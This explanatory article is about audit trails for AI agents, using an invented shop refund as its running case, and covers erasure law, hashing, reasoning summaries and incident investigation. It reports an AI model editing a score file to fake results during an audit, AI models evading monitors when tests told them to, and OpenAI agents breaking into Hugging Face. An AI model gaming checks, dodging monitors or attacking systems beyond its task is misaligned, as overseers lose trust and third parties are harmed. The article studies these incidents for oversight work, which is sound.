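The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way to data protection law, while the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations, so the two laws are slightly circular. The Omnibus doesn't resolve this, as it restates that the AI Act doesn't affect the GDPR. The most sensible reading is probably that the bank may keep the events Article 12 calls for during those six months, even if an applicant asks for erasure, but can't use the minimum to justify keeping whole conversations that serve no logging purpose.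 No court has had to apply the minimum to a high-risk system, since the duty hasn't taken effect.

An append-only table blocks lawful deletions as well as dishonest ones. The shop's PostgreSQL triggers would reject both, and an Oracle immutable table would reject both until the row's 365-day retention period ended. The shop could disable its triggers for each request, but deleting a row would also break the hash chain, and the accountant would see the same mismatch whether the shop or a thief had deleted it.

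The nearest official position concerns blockchains, which also resist deletion. In guidelines published for consultation in April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that an organisation can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not erasing data, and must plan for erasure when it designs the system. The Board advised organisations to avoid putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, and to prefer designs that store the data elsewhere. The guidelines don't bind the shop or mention audit tables, but the same reasoning applies to any data store that its operator has deliberately designed to prevent deletion.

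### Why a hash can still identify someone

A hash stored in place of personal data can still reveal that data, because anyone can hash every plausible value and look for a match. This works even though the hash function can't be reversed.

British mobile numbers start with 07 and have nine more digits, so there are at most a billion. A computer that hashes a million a second can try them all in about 17 minutes, and a good graphics card needs about a second. Dates of birth are even easier, since a century has only about 36,500. The strength of SHA-256 doesn't help when there are so few possible inputs.

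Long messages are harder to guess from their hashes, but someone who suspects a message's exact wording can still check for it. If a manager thinks an employee asked the company's assistant "How do I report my boss?", he can hash that sentence and search the trail for the same hash. The European Data Protection Board therefore generally treats hashes of personal data as personal data.

A secret salt defeats the guessing. The recorder generates a long random number for each message and hashes the two together:

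```
stored value = H( salt, message )
```

With a 256-bit salt, an attacker who guesses the message correctly still can't check the guess. The shop has to store the salt apart from the audit row, somewhere it can be deleted. If the salt is in the next column, the attacker can include it in each attempt.

### Keeping the content apart

The simplest design leaves only a salted hash in the permanent record. For the £40 refund, it works like this:

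1. The application generates a random salt for the customer's message.
2. It saves the message and the salt in an ordinary table that allows deletion, under the event's random reference.
3. It writes the audit row with the salted hash in place of the message.
4. When the shop has to erase the message, it deletes the message and the salt from the ordinary table.

The audit row hasn't changed, so the chain still verifies and the accountant's old digests still match. The shop can prove that it recorded a £40 refund on order 5531 at 10:25 and that a message went with it, but no longer what the message said. If the customer later produces a screenshot, nobody can check it against the hash, because the salt is gone. The shop could avoid this by giving her a copy of the message and its salt before deleting its own, so that she could prove what she wrote.

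The permanent row may still identify her through her customer number, the order number and the payment reference. The shop can replace the customer number with a random identifier and keep the link between the two in the deletable table, but the payment company can still connect a £40 refund at 10:25 to her card. The safest approach is to treat the row as personal data, store as few fields as possible, and have a lawful reason and an end date for keeping them.

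### Destroying the key

Deleting a message from the table leaves any copies in place. The shop keeps an encrypted copy of the trail in the accountant's account, and if that copy is in WORM storage, nobody can remove the customer's message from it before the lock expires. Engineers handle this with key destruction, also called crypto-shredding. The application encrypts each person's content under a separate key before writing it anywhere, so every table, backup and locked copy contains only the encrypted text. The shop can then erase the customer's messages by destroying her key.

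Every hash still matches after that because the hashes cover the encrypted text. The shop can prove that an encrypted message of a certain length existed and has not been altered since, but nobody can read it. NIST accepts a similar method for wiping whole storage devices.

The shop can't prove that it destroyed every copy of the key. Last night's backup of the key store probably contains a copy, and a host administrator may have copied the key from the machine's memory. The key store therefore needs short-lived backups and as few readers as possible, and it must never go into WORM storage. The encrypted text will also remain for years after the key is destroyed, so a future weakness in the encryption could expose it. That risk is small for a complaint about a lamp, but a hospital might reasonably refuse to accept it.

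One key per person also works badly for conversations. If the customer writes that her neighbour broke the lamp while drunk, the neighbour's data is encrypted under her key. Erasing it for him means destroying that key, which makes the rest of her messages unreadable. Using a key for each message avoids this and adds little overhead, but the key store needs an index of who appears in which message.

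### Redacting before writing

The shop can also keep some personal data out of the trail. Before the recorder saves a prompt, a redaction program replaces names, addresses and card numbers with labels such as "[CARD NUMBER]". If the program finds all the personal data, none has to be erased later.

Software that removes personal data from log entries before they are stored will miss some of it. It can easily detect card numbers because they have a fixed format, but it may not detect that "the only dentist in our village" identifies someone. Whatever it misses goes into a table that blocks deletion. It can also remove too much, for example by treating an order number as a phone number.

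If the shop redacts text before logging it, it can later prove what the redacted version contained and that nobody has changed it, but not what the model received, because the model usually gets the original. If a customer hid an instruction to the agent in the address field, redacting the address would also remove the evidence. The shop should record the version of the redaction program with each row, so that a reviewer can at least work out which kinds of text it would have removed. Redaction is best for data that no investigator will ever need, such as passwords and full card numbers.

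### Dropping expired partitions

None of these methods limits the trail's growth. If the shop partitions its audit table by month, it can drop a whole month once all the records in it are old enough. If it keeps records for six months, the AI Act's minimum, it can drop the March partition at the start of October, when the rows from 31 March are six months old and those from 1 March are seven.

Before dropping March, the shop should verify its hash chain and send the accountant the final hash and the number of rows. It should also add a row to the current month recording who approved the deletion and under which retention rule. April's first record already includes March's last hash, so a reviewer can start from that hash and verify every record from April onwards. She can prove that a March log with that final hash existed and that the shop announced its removal, but not what the log contained.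 If someone else kept a copy of March, she can still test whether it is genuine.

A customer in a dispute with the shop may need one of March's records after the shop has deleted the rest. The shop can keep the £40 record with its Merkle proof and delete the other rows. As long as the accountant has March's Merkle root, she can check the remaining record against it.

Scheduled expiry isn't enough when a customer asks for erasure in April, because the shop can't drop all of March's records just to remove hers. But if the shop keeps message contents in separate partitions and drops those every week or two, little of that content will be left by the time most requests arrive. The shop still has to act on each request without undue delay and shouldn't just wait for the next drop.

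| Design | What remains provable after deletion | What is lost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content kept apart | The event's time, action and amount; that a message existed | The message, unless someone else has it with its salt | The remaining fields still identify the person |
| Key destroyed | That an unaltered encrypted message existed | Any way to read it | A surviving copy of the key |
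| Redacted before writing | The redacted text | What the model actually received | Personal data that the program missed |
| Partition dropped | That a log with a given final hash existed | Every record in it, apart from any saved with a proof | Dropping records needed for a dispute |

For the shop, the best combination is to redact card numbers, keep messages in a separate table with salted hashes, and encrypt them in the outside copy under keys it can destroy. It can then drop the messages after a few weeks and the bare refund records when its accounting duties end. A shop can't apply most of these measures to plain prompts it has already written to an immutable table, so it has to decide before the agent's first conversation.

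### What the model provider keeps

The customer's message also passes through the company that runs the model. Providers usually keep API inputs and outputs for a limited time to investigate abuse. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a standard limit of 30 days, with exceptions. Anthropic could keep content that its systems flagged as breaking its usage rules for up to two years. Features that store files or conversations for the shop have separate retention periods, and the shop may have to delete that data itself. Providers change these terms often, so the shop should save a dated copy of the terms it agreed to.

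A provider may also have to keep data that it promised to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers and lasted until late September. It didn't cover customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI hadn't stored their outputs.

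Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider answers a prompt without storing the prompt or the answer, except where the contract allows it, such as to meet legal requirements. It may still keep billing records, such as the time of a call and the amount of text. These agreements generally need the provider's approval and exclude features that depend on storage. They suit a hospital or a bank because data the provider never stored can't leak from its logs and doesn't have to be erased from them.

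Providers' deletion policies also remove evidence that could help settle a dispute. If the shop's trail shows that the model proposed a £4 refund and the developer insists it proposed £40, the provider might still have the original answer on the second day, though customers can't normally retrieve these logs themselves. The provider keeps no copy under zero retention, and under the standard terms it would usually delete its copy within a month, well before most disputes reach a lawyer. The shop therefore needs to preserve its own evidence of what the model returned.

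## Why a record of invocations is not a record of model reasoning

Suppose the shop does preserve everything the model returned on the morning of the £40 refund. Event 202 then contains the proposed refund and the model's short explanation, "item damaged, limit waived". The hash chain verifies and the accountant's digest matches. A manager who reads the row might conclude that the model offered £40 because the lamp was broken.

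She may be right, but the trail can't establish it. The intact row proves that the recorder stored those four words at 10:25. The hash would be the same whether the words describe what led the model to £40 or are a plausible explanation for a refund that had another cause.

### From the invocation to the cause

The shop made the call to the model, so it has the whole invocation and can store it.

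The full chain of thought is the exact text the model writes as it works through a problem. When the shop rents a model from a provider, this text stays on the provider's servers, and the shop gets at most a summary.

A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of multiplications. This internal computation produces the chain of thought just as it produces the answer, so the chain of thought isn't a record of the computation and may leave out some of what affects the answer. But a written step can help produce the next one, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it generates later ones.

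The cause of the output is whatever led the model to reply with a £40 refund instead of something else. That is a fact about what would have happened under different conditions, so nobody can record it.

| | Who holds it | Whether the shop can store it | What an unaltered copy proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | The shop | Yes | That the recorder stored these inputs and outputs |
| Provider's summary | The provider, and the shop if it asks | Yes, if the provider returns it | That the recorder stored this description of the working |
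| Full chain of thought | Whoever runs the model | In full for a model it runs itself, usually only encrypted for a hosted one | That the recorder stored this text as the model's working |
| Internal computation | The machine running the model, briefly | Not for a hosted model | Which numbers the machine saved, but not what they mean |
| Cause of the output | Nobody | No, though it can store the results of tests | Nothing, because there is no copy |

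Suppose the application looked up the customer at 10:24, found a note in her file, "VIP, keep happy", and added it to the model's input. The four stored words could then be authentic and still mislead the manager. The summary might have left out the note even though the full chain of thought mentioned it. Or the chain of thought might have left it out too, even though the note made the model more likely to pay.

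The rest of the trail casts doubt on "Limit waived", which is half of the explanation. A person at the shop would have to waive the limit, but the approval field for this refund contains "None requested". Readers can see this conflict without knowing how the model works.

The links between rows don't show why the model acted, either. Event 201 is the parent of event 202, which shows that the model received the customer's message before it proposed the refund, but not that the message caused the proposal. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that even with a good trail, the bank in their mortgage example would have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why its customer got unsuitable advice.

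The shop can interview its developer and manager, but asking the model is less useful. A model asked about an old decision generates new text, as Cursor's agent did when Crane asked it why it had deleted the PocketOS database.

### What the providers return

As of late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI returns the full chain of thought of its current hosted models through its standard API.

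Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that the readable reasoning in a response is always a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning. Each response also has a signature field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The shop sends this field back unchanged in the next turn, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

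Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, omit even the summary by default. This could leave an unintended gap in the shop's trail. Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries by default and Opus 4.7 doesn't, so if a developer changed only the model's name in the code, the reasoning field would be empty from that day on, even though the rows would keep arriving on time and the chain would still verify.

Patrick McCanna expected to find the model's reasoning in the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but found a 600-character signature and no text. He advises people to know this before promising anyone an audit trail, and says that getting the full text requires an enterprise agreement.

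AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy.

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but doesn't show them through its API. If a customer asks OpenAI not to store its responses, or has a zero-retention agreement, it receives the reasoning in encrypted form to send back later. OpenAI's older guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users of o3 and o4-mini saw the reasoning only as a summary, "for safety".

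An organization that wants the full text of a model's chain of thought can run an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that define it) anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return that text when hosting gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and says that OpenAI's own hosted models won't offer this for now.

The encrypted copy is worth keeping even though the shop can't read it, and it can go in the hash chain like any other value. If Anthropic ever decrypted it for a court, the accountant's digest would help show that it was the same encrypted text the shop had recorded that morning. That depends on Anthropic still having the key and agreeing to use it, so the shop shouldn't make it the basis of a legal defence.

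Telling the model to include its reasons in the answer doesn't solve these problems. Anthropic warns that several current models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the response. If the shop asks only for a short justification, it gets one, but nobody knows how that justification relates to what caused the answer.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output. They can't observe the cause directly, so they introduce one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

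Two studies from 2023 started this line of work. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, and Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted chains of thought to see whether the answers changed. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), these studies showed that the written explanation is often a rationalisation after the fact.

The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), which used six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out a hint were longer than those that acknowledged one, so length does not indicate honesty. These results cover only two models, both now old.

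Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 mostly academic questions, some at graduate level. The total of 41,832 runs works out to each model answering every question once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint.

| What Young measured | Share of influenced cases that acknowledged the hint |
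|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model, Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Highest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
| Hints that appealed to consistency | 35.5% |
| Hints that invited the model to agree with someone | 53.9% |
| Keyword search of the reasoning text | About 87.5% |
| Keyword search of the final answer | About 28.6% |

Even the best model left out the hint in one case in ten. So the shop can't conclude that the VIP note had no effect on the £40 refund just because the stored reasoning doesn't mention it. The type of influence matters too. Models acknowledged hints that invite agreement only about half the time, and the VIP note resembles those hints.

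The last two rows of the table are a problem for anyone who audits a hosted model, because the shop gets the answer but not the reasoning text. Young takes the gap between the rows to mean that models recognise the hint internally and systematically suppress it in the answer, but a keyword count can't establish that. A final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning, so it has fewer chances to mention the hint, and a keyword in the reasoning may show only that the model repeated the hint while reading the question.

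The percentages also depend on the grading method. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On the hints that invite agreement, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Because each version was run only once, some of the switches might also have happened without the hint. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but these problems could not explain a fifty-point gap.

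Another result Young cites suggests that the omissions aren't random. When Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles, it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An audit trail of such explanations would record most of the misleading influences but very few of the helpful ones.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The most recent evidence on a leading commercial model comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness because it requires only that a reader can work out particular things about the model's behaviour from the chain of thought, whether or not the text is a full account of them.

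OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. There are three kinds of question:

- In intervention tests, OpenAI changes something in the input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to decide whether the change influenced the answer.
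- In process tests, the task has few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

The score multiplies how often the monitor answers yes when yes is correct by how often it answers no when no is correct. A monitor that always answers yes has a perfect first rate but scores zero, because its second rate is zero.

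Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on average with Astra than with Sol at most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought are shorter, often omit or weaken the evidence, and are more often empty or nearly empty. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length.

In two sets of tests it didn't. One of them, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, closely resembles the refund case. The altered input shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it. "Item damaged, limit waived" would be the same kind of rationale if the VIP note had caused the waiver.

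However, monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. In Patient Opinion, this was because Astra's final answers more often cited the altered input. That helps the shop a little, since it already stores the final answers. But OpenAI found that monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors with the actions alone, so a customer who can't see the reasoning has weaker evidence.

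OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when tests instructed it to, and that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in the company's alignment tests. These results may not apply to the newer versions OpenAI has since released.

If chains of thought are getting shorter, an empty reasoning field becomes harder to interpret. The model may have written nothing, the provider may have withheld the text, or the recorder may have failed. The operator can separate these cases by storing the display setting it requested and any reasoning token count the provider returned. OpenAI's API reports that count with each response.

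Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass internal states through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it writes a word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until humans could no longer see the reasoning steps at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

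### Why running the call again doesn't recover the reasoning

An investigator cannot recover the missing reasoning by sending the recorded inputs of event 201 to the model again. The shop can do this safely with a dummy refund tool that pays nobody, but the rerun generates a new chain of thought for a new answer, and the provider withholds that chain of thought too.

A rerun may also produce a different answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose the model had a 70% chance of proposing the refund and a 30% chance of first asking the customer for a photograph. About three reruns in ten would then ask for the photograph, which the original run did not do. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different choice near the start can change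 the rest of the answer.

Some systems let developers turn sampling off, so that the software always selects the most likely token. The results can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The difference is tiny, but it can change which token is selected when two are nearly tied.

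The provider may have changed the model without renaming it, or retired it so that no customer can run it. Saved reasoning doesn't always carry over to a replacement. For example, OpenAI's API drops encrypted reasoning when a customer moves to a different model family. The shop's data has also changed. Order 5531 now appears as refunded, so a rerun that looks up the order gets different information unless the investigator supplies the recorded result.

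Even if the rerun produces £40, the model could have reached that amount through different reasoning each time.

The exception is anyone who has both the model's weights and every token of the original run, including the chain of thought. They can feed those tokens back through the model, without sampling new ones, and recompute its internal states almost exactly. A company that ran gpt-oss on its own server and kept all the tokens could do this years later. A customer of a hosted model cannot, because they have neither the weights nor the full set of tokens.

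### Changing the input to find the cause

Reruns are more useful for testing which parts of the input affect the output. The shop can change one part, run the call many times and see whether the refunds change. This is the hint experiment in reverse, because it starts from a suspicious output and removes possible causes one at a time. The following results, from 100 runs of each version, are invented.

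| Input to the model | Runs that proposed a refund over £30 |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 82 |
| Without the statement that the lamp arrived broken | 79 |
| Without the VIP note | 9 |
| Without either | 8 |

With 100 runs of each version, chance can produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points between two rates near 80%. The difference between 82% and 79% could therefore be chance, but the drop to 9% is too large to be. The stored text gave the damage as the reason, but the test suggests the reason was the note.

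The test measures what the model tends to do, so it can give only a probability that the note caused a particular refund. If the note never makes a large refund less likely, then about 89% of the large refunds made with the note present, or (82 − 9) / 82, wouldn't have happened without it. The £40 refund at 10:25 could have been among the other 11%.

Removing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the four results had been 82, 80, 81 and 5. Removing either the damage or the note changes almost nothing, because the other is enough to get the customer her money. Only removing both shows that they mattered. An investigator with ten possible causes would need 1,024 versions to test every combination, so she has to choose which to test, and she can't find a cause she never thought of removing.

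To run these tests, the shop needs the same model version and the original text, since it can't delete a sentence from a hash. Both are available for only a limited time under the retention plan, which deletes messages after a few weeks, so the shop should run the tests soon after a complaint arrives and store the results with the exact inputs used.

Providers may restrict tests in the middle of a conversation. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API returns an error if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a stored block of reasoning. The customer can drop the affected blocks, but then the model runs without its earlier reasoning, so the rerun is less like the original. This restriction doesn't affect a test of the refund decision, because event 201 was the first call in the conversation and had no earlier reasoning attached, but it might affect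 a test of event 205, which followed the refund.

### Reading the model's internal states

Changing parts of a prompt and rerunning the model can show which parts affected the output, but not how the model used them. Interpretability researchers try to learn this by studying the model's internal computation.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Anthropic in July, introduces a way to translate such a state into words. The researchers measured how a small change in the state at one layer and position alters the final layer's state at that position and all later ones. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to get one large table of numbers, J, for each layer. A reading then works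 like this:

```
reading = softmax( W × norm( J × state ) )
```

J converts the state into the form that the last layer uses, and the function norm rescales the result. W, the table the model uses to turn its final state into scores, then gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words at the top of the resulting list are those that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to use at some point. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical name for J.

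Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude answering 8 when given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens used in the paper shows it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. This change shows that the pattern was a step in computing the answer rather than a by-product.

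The method can pick up things the text leaves out. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the score file to make the results look good. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as it typed the false values. An audit trail would have recorded the edit but not that word. However, Anthropic describes only a reading in this case, not a swap, so the evidence that "manipulation" played a part in the edit is weaker than in the spider case.

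The researchers call the lens imperfect. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When they changed "Spanish" to "French" in those patterns, Claude misidentified the language of a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. This suggests that the model does much of its computation in activity the lens doesn't detect.

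Ordinary audit tables don't contain the model's internal states, mainly because those states exist only on the machine that runs the model. The Anthropic and OpenAI APIs return text and encrypted text, not internal states.

Size is another obstacle. Suppose a model has 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per state, at two bytes each. Every token then produces 2 megabytes, and a conversation of 2,000 tokens produces 4 gigabytes. By comparison, each Flight Recorder event takes 512 bytes. A provider could save much less data by keeping only the top few words from the lens at each step, but an unaltered copy of that list would prove only what the lens had returned.

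### Whether to store the reasoning text

The stored reasoning text may not match the cause of the model's output, which is a reason to leave it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the Flight Recorder because it is unstable, sensitive and sometimes contractually off limits. These practical reasons don't depend on the faithfulness experiments, which strengthen the case for omitting the text.

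Each reason has some merit. The change in Claude's default shows how unstable the text is. A chain of thought about a refund will probably repeat the customer's complaint, which gives the shop another copy to erase. The contractual reason depends on the provider's terms. Providers of hosted models have largely settled the question anyway, since they don't hand over the full text.

TechTarget recommends recording "model reasoning", in which it includes the data, context, guardrails, policy rules and external resources behind a decision. Most of those are inputs and checks, which the shop's trail already records in events 201 to 203. A company could follow much of that guidance without recording any chain of thought, and the record would be more reliable because it would show what the model received rather than the model's own account of it.

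The better argument for keeping the reasoning text is that it helps investigators find things. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning caught more than those that couldn't, even though the reasoning was often incomplete. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also used the agents' reasoning. Even an unfaithful text can contain a file name, a plan or a misunderstanding that an investigator wouldn't otherwise have thought to look for.

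For the shop, storing the provider's summary is worth the small overhead, as long as nobody treats it as a finding. The summary belongs in the deletable table with the customer's messages, and a salted hash of it belongs in the audit row. The column's name matters more than how the summary is stored. Calling it `provider_summary` instead of `reason` makes the source clear, so the manager is less likely to read "item damaged, limit waived" as the reason for the refund. She can then test the summary by checking whether the lamp was damaged, asking who could have waived the limit, and running the call again without the sentence about the damage.

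## Using the trail after an incident

Two weeks after the Monday of the three refunds, the shop's manager finds that its payment account holds £126 less than it should according to the audit trail. The trail lists refunds of £12, £4 and £25 for that Monday. She asks the outside accountant to find out what happened.

The accountant first has the shop suspend its scheduled deletions, which erase customers' messages after a few weeks. She then restores a backup of the trail on her own server, so that she can't damage the original and nobody at the shop can change her copy.

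### From stored rows to an account

She checks the hashes before she relies on any row. The 10:00 digest in her mailbox matches the restored rows, so nobody has changed those rows since 10:00. The 11:00 digest is 23, but the restored rows give 88, so somebody has changed that hour's records since the digest left the shop. She can still use the damaged part of the trail for leads.

Then she sets the time range. A search that started at 10:24 on Monday would miss the release of rule set 3, which should have contained the £30 limit, so she starts from the agent's launch. She ends at the present, because corrections arrive later than the rows they correct. The payment company's log uses UTC while the shop's screens show British Summer Time, so 10:25 on the screens is 09:25 in the log. The clocks may also differ by a few seconds. She can measure that difference using the £12 refund, which both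 logs contain, and allow for it in other entries.

Identifiers connect the rows. She uses the payment reference P-8816 to find event 204, then follows the parent references back to the customer's message in event 201. All these rows should describe the same refund, but events 203 and 204 contain £4, while the model's proposal in event 202 is still for £40. A forger who edits only the amounts leaves contradictions like this one, and a reviewer who looks at one row at a time won't see them.

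She gets the payment company's log directly from the payment company, since the shop could edit a copy before forwarding it. She loads it into a table called `payment_log` and compares it with the trail:

```sql
SELECT event_id, payment_ref, s.amount AS recorded, p.amount AS paid
FROM (SELECT event_id, amount, details->>'payment_ref' AS payment_ref
      FROM audit.events WHERE event_type = 'refund_end') AS s
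FULL JOIN payment_log AS p USING (payment_ref)
WHERE s.amount IS DISTINCT FROM p.amount;
```

The query pairs completed refunds with payments by their reference and returns the pairs whose amounts differ. An ordinary join would drop any payment that has no row in the trail. `FULL JOIN` keeps it, with the missing side blank. The query finds two problems, which together account for the £126:

| event_id | payment_ref | recorded | paid |
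|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | P-8816 | 4.00 | 40.00 |
| | P-8907 | | 90.00 |

The digests help her decide what went wrong in each case. She puts £40 back into the altered rows of her copy and recomputes the chain, which now gives 23 at 11:00 and 85 at noon, matching the digests for those times. With a real hash function, that match would be practically conclusive evidence that the original amount was £40. Every later digest matches too, so nobody has removed a £90 row that any digest covered. Either the recorder never wrote one, or somebody deleted it before the next hourly digest.

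| Payment log and trail | If the digests match | If the digests don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts differ | The recorder wrote the wrong amount, or somebody changed it before the next digest | Somebody probably changed the row later |
| Payment without a row | The recorder missed it, or somebody deleted the row before the next digest | Somebody may have deleted the row later |
| Row without a payment | The payment failed, or somebody wrote a false row | Somebody may have added the row later |

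The payment company can also make mistakes, so when a lot of money is at stake she should ask for the customer's bank statement too. The company's log may contain the network address that sent the request for the £90. If the address belongs to the developer's computer, the request probably came from the test script, which has a copy of the payment password, though the address doesn't show who was using the computer.

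Her written account should include what she couldn't establish. She doesn't know who changed the £40, because anyone with superuser or host administrator access could have done it. The change happened in the two weeks between the 11:00 digest and the backup, and she can't narrow that down from the digests. The approval record shows that the manager allowed refunds up to £30, but the trail doesn't show why the model offered £40. She also can't say whether the test script did anything that no outside company logged. If she left these points out, a reader could easily assume that nothing else had happened.

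### Finding the right rows

The accountant could follow the refund because its rows had separate fields for the payment reference and the parent event. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much such fields help. They planted failures in simulated agent logs, then compared a text search of a plain log with lookups in the Flight Recorder's named fields. They measured precision (the share of results that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant events found).

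| Query | Text search | Precision of text search | Precision of field lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safety check evaluated the action? | 79 matches, 1 relevant | 0.013 | 1.0 |
| Did another agent delegate the action? | 13 matches, 1 relevant | 0.077 | 1.0 |
| Was the agent reading the test environment's settings? | 2 matches, 1 relevant | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Text search for the word "delegation" returned every delegation in the log, relevant or not, because it can't follow a link from one event to its parent. It also couldn't reconstruct the chain of events from a poisoned document to the harmful action at all. The field lookups also had perfect recall on the five queries about that incident.

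The scores are inflated because the researchers also wrote the queries, so they knew which field held each answer. A real investigator often doesn't know what she is looking for. The researchers also used a plain JSON log for comparison, although many companies already have monitoring software that can search by field. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against generalising from the result. The result does support a modest recommendation to give each fact its own field. The hash chain did not improve these scores, since the version with named fields and no hashes did just as well.

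### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in internal testing at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had far more records than the shop's accountant had, and those records belonged to different organisations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attacker. It reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours, work that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that expects to use AI to read its logs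 should check beforehand that its model will process them.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. The main source was a set of logs that the agent had left on an outside machine, rather than Hugging Face's own platform logs. The company matched the actions in those logs against its own records. It recovered only some of the agent's logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted material, so the true number of actions is probably higher.

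Hugging Face couldn't tell from any of this whose agent it was, and on 16 July it still didn't know which model had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about the credentials. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies therefore made the connection nine days after the main intrusion began on 11 July and seven days after it ended. Like the accountant, the investigators needed identifiers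 that appeared in records kept by two parties.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some warning signals could have prompted an earlier response. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Another alert, on 5 July, led them to a compromised internal system, which they took offline. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that agents were communicating with one another, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

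### What the agents' reasoning added

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to the agents' reasoning text. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full chain of thought from one run. They found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

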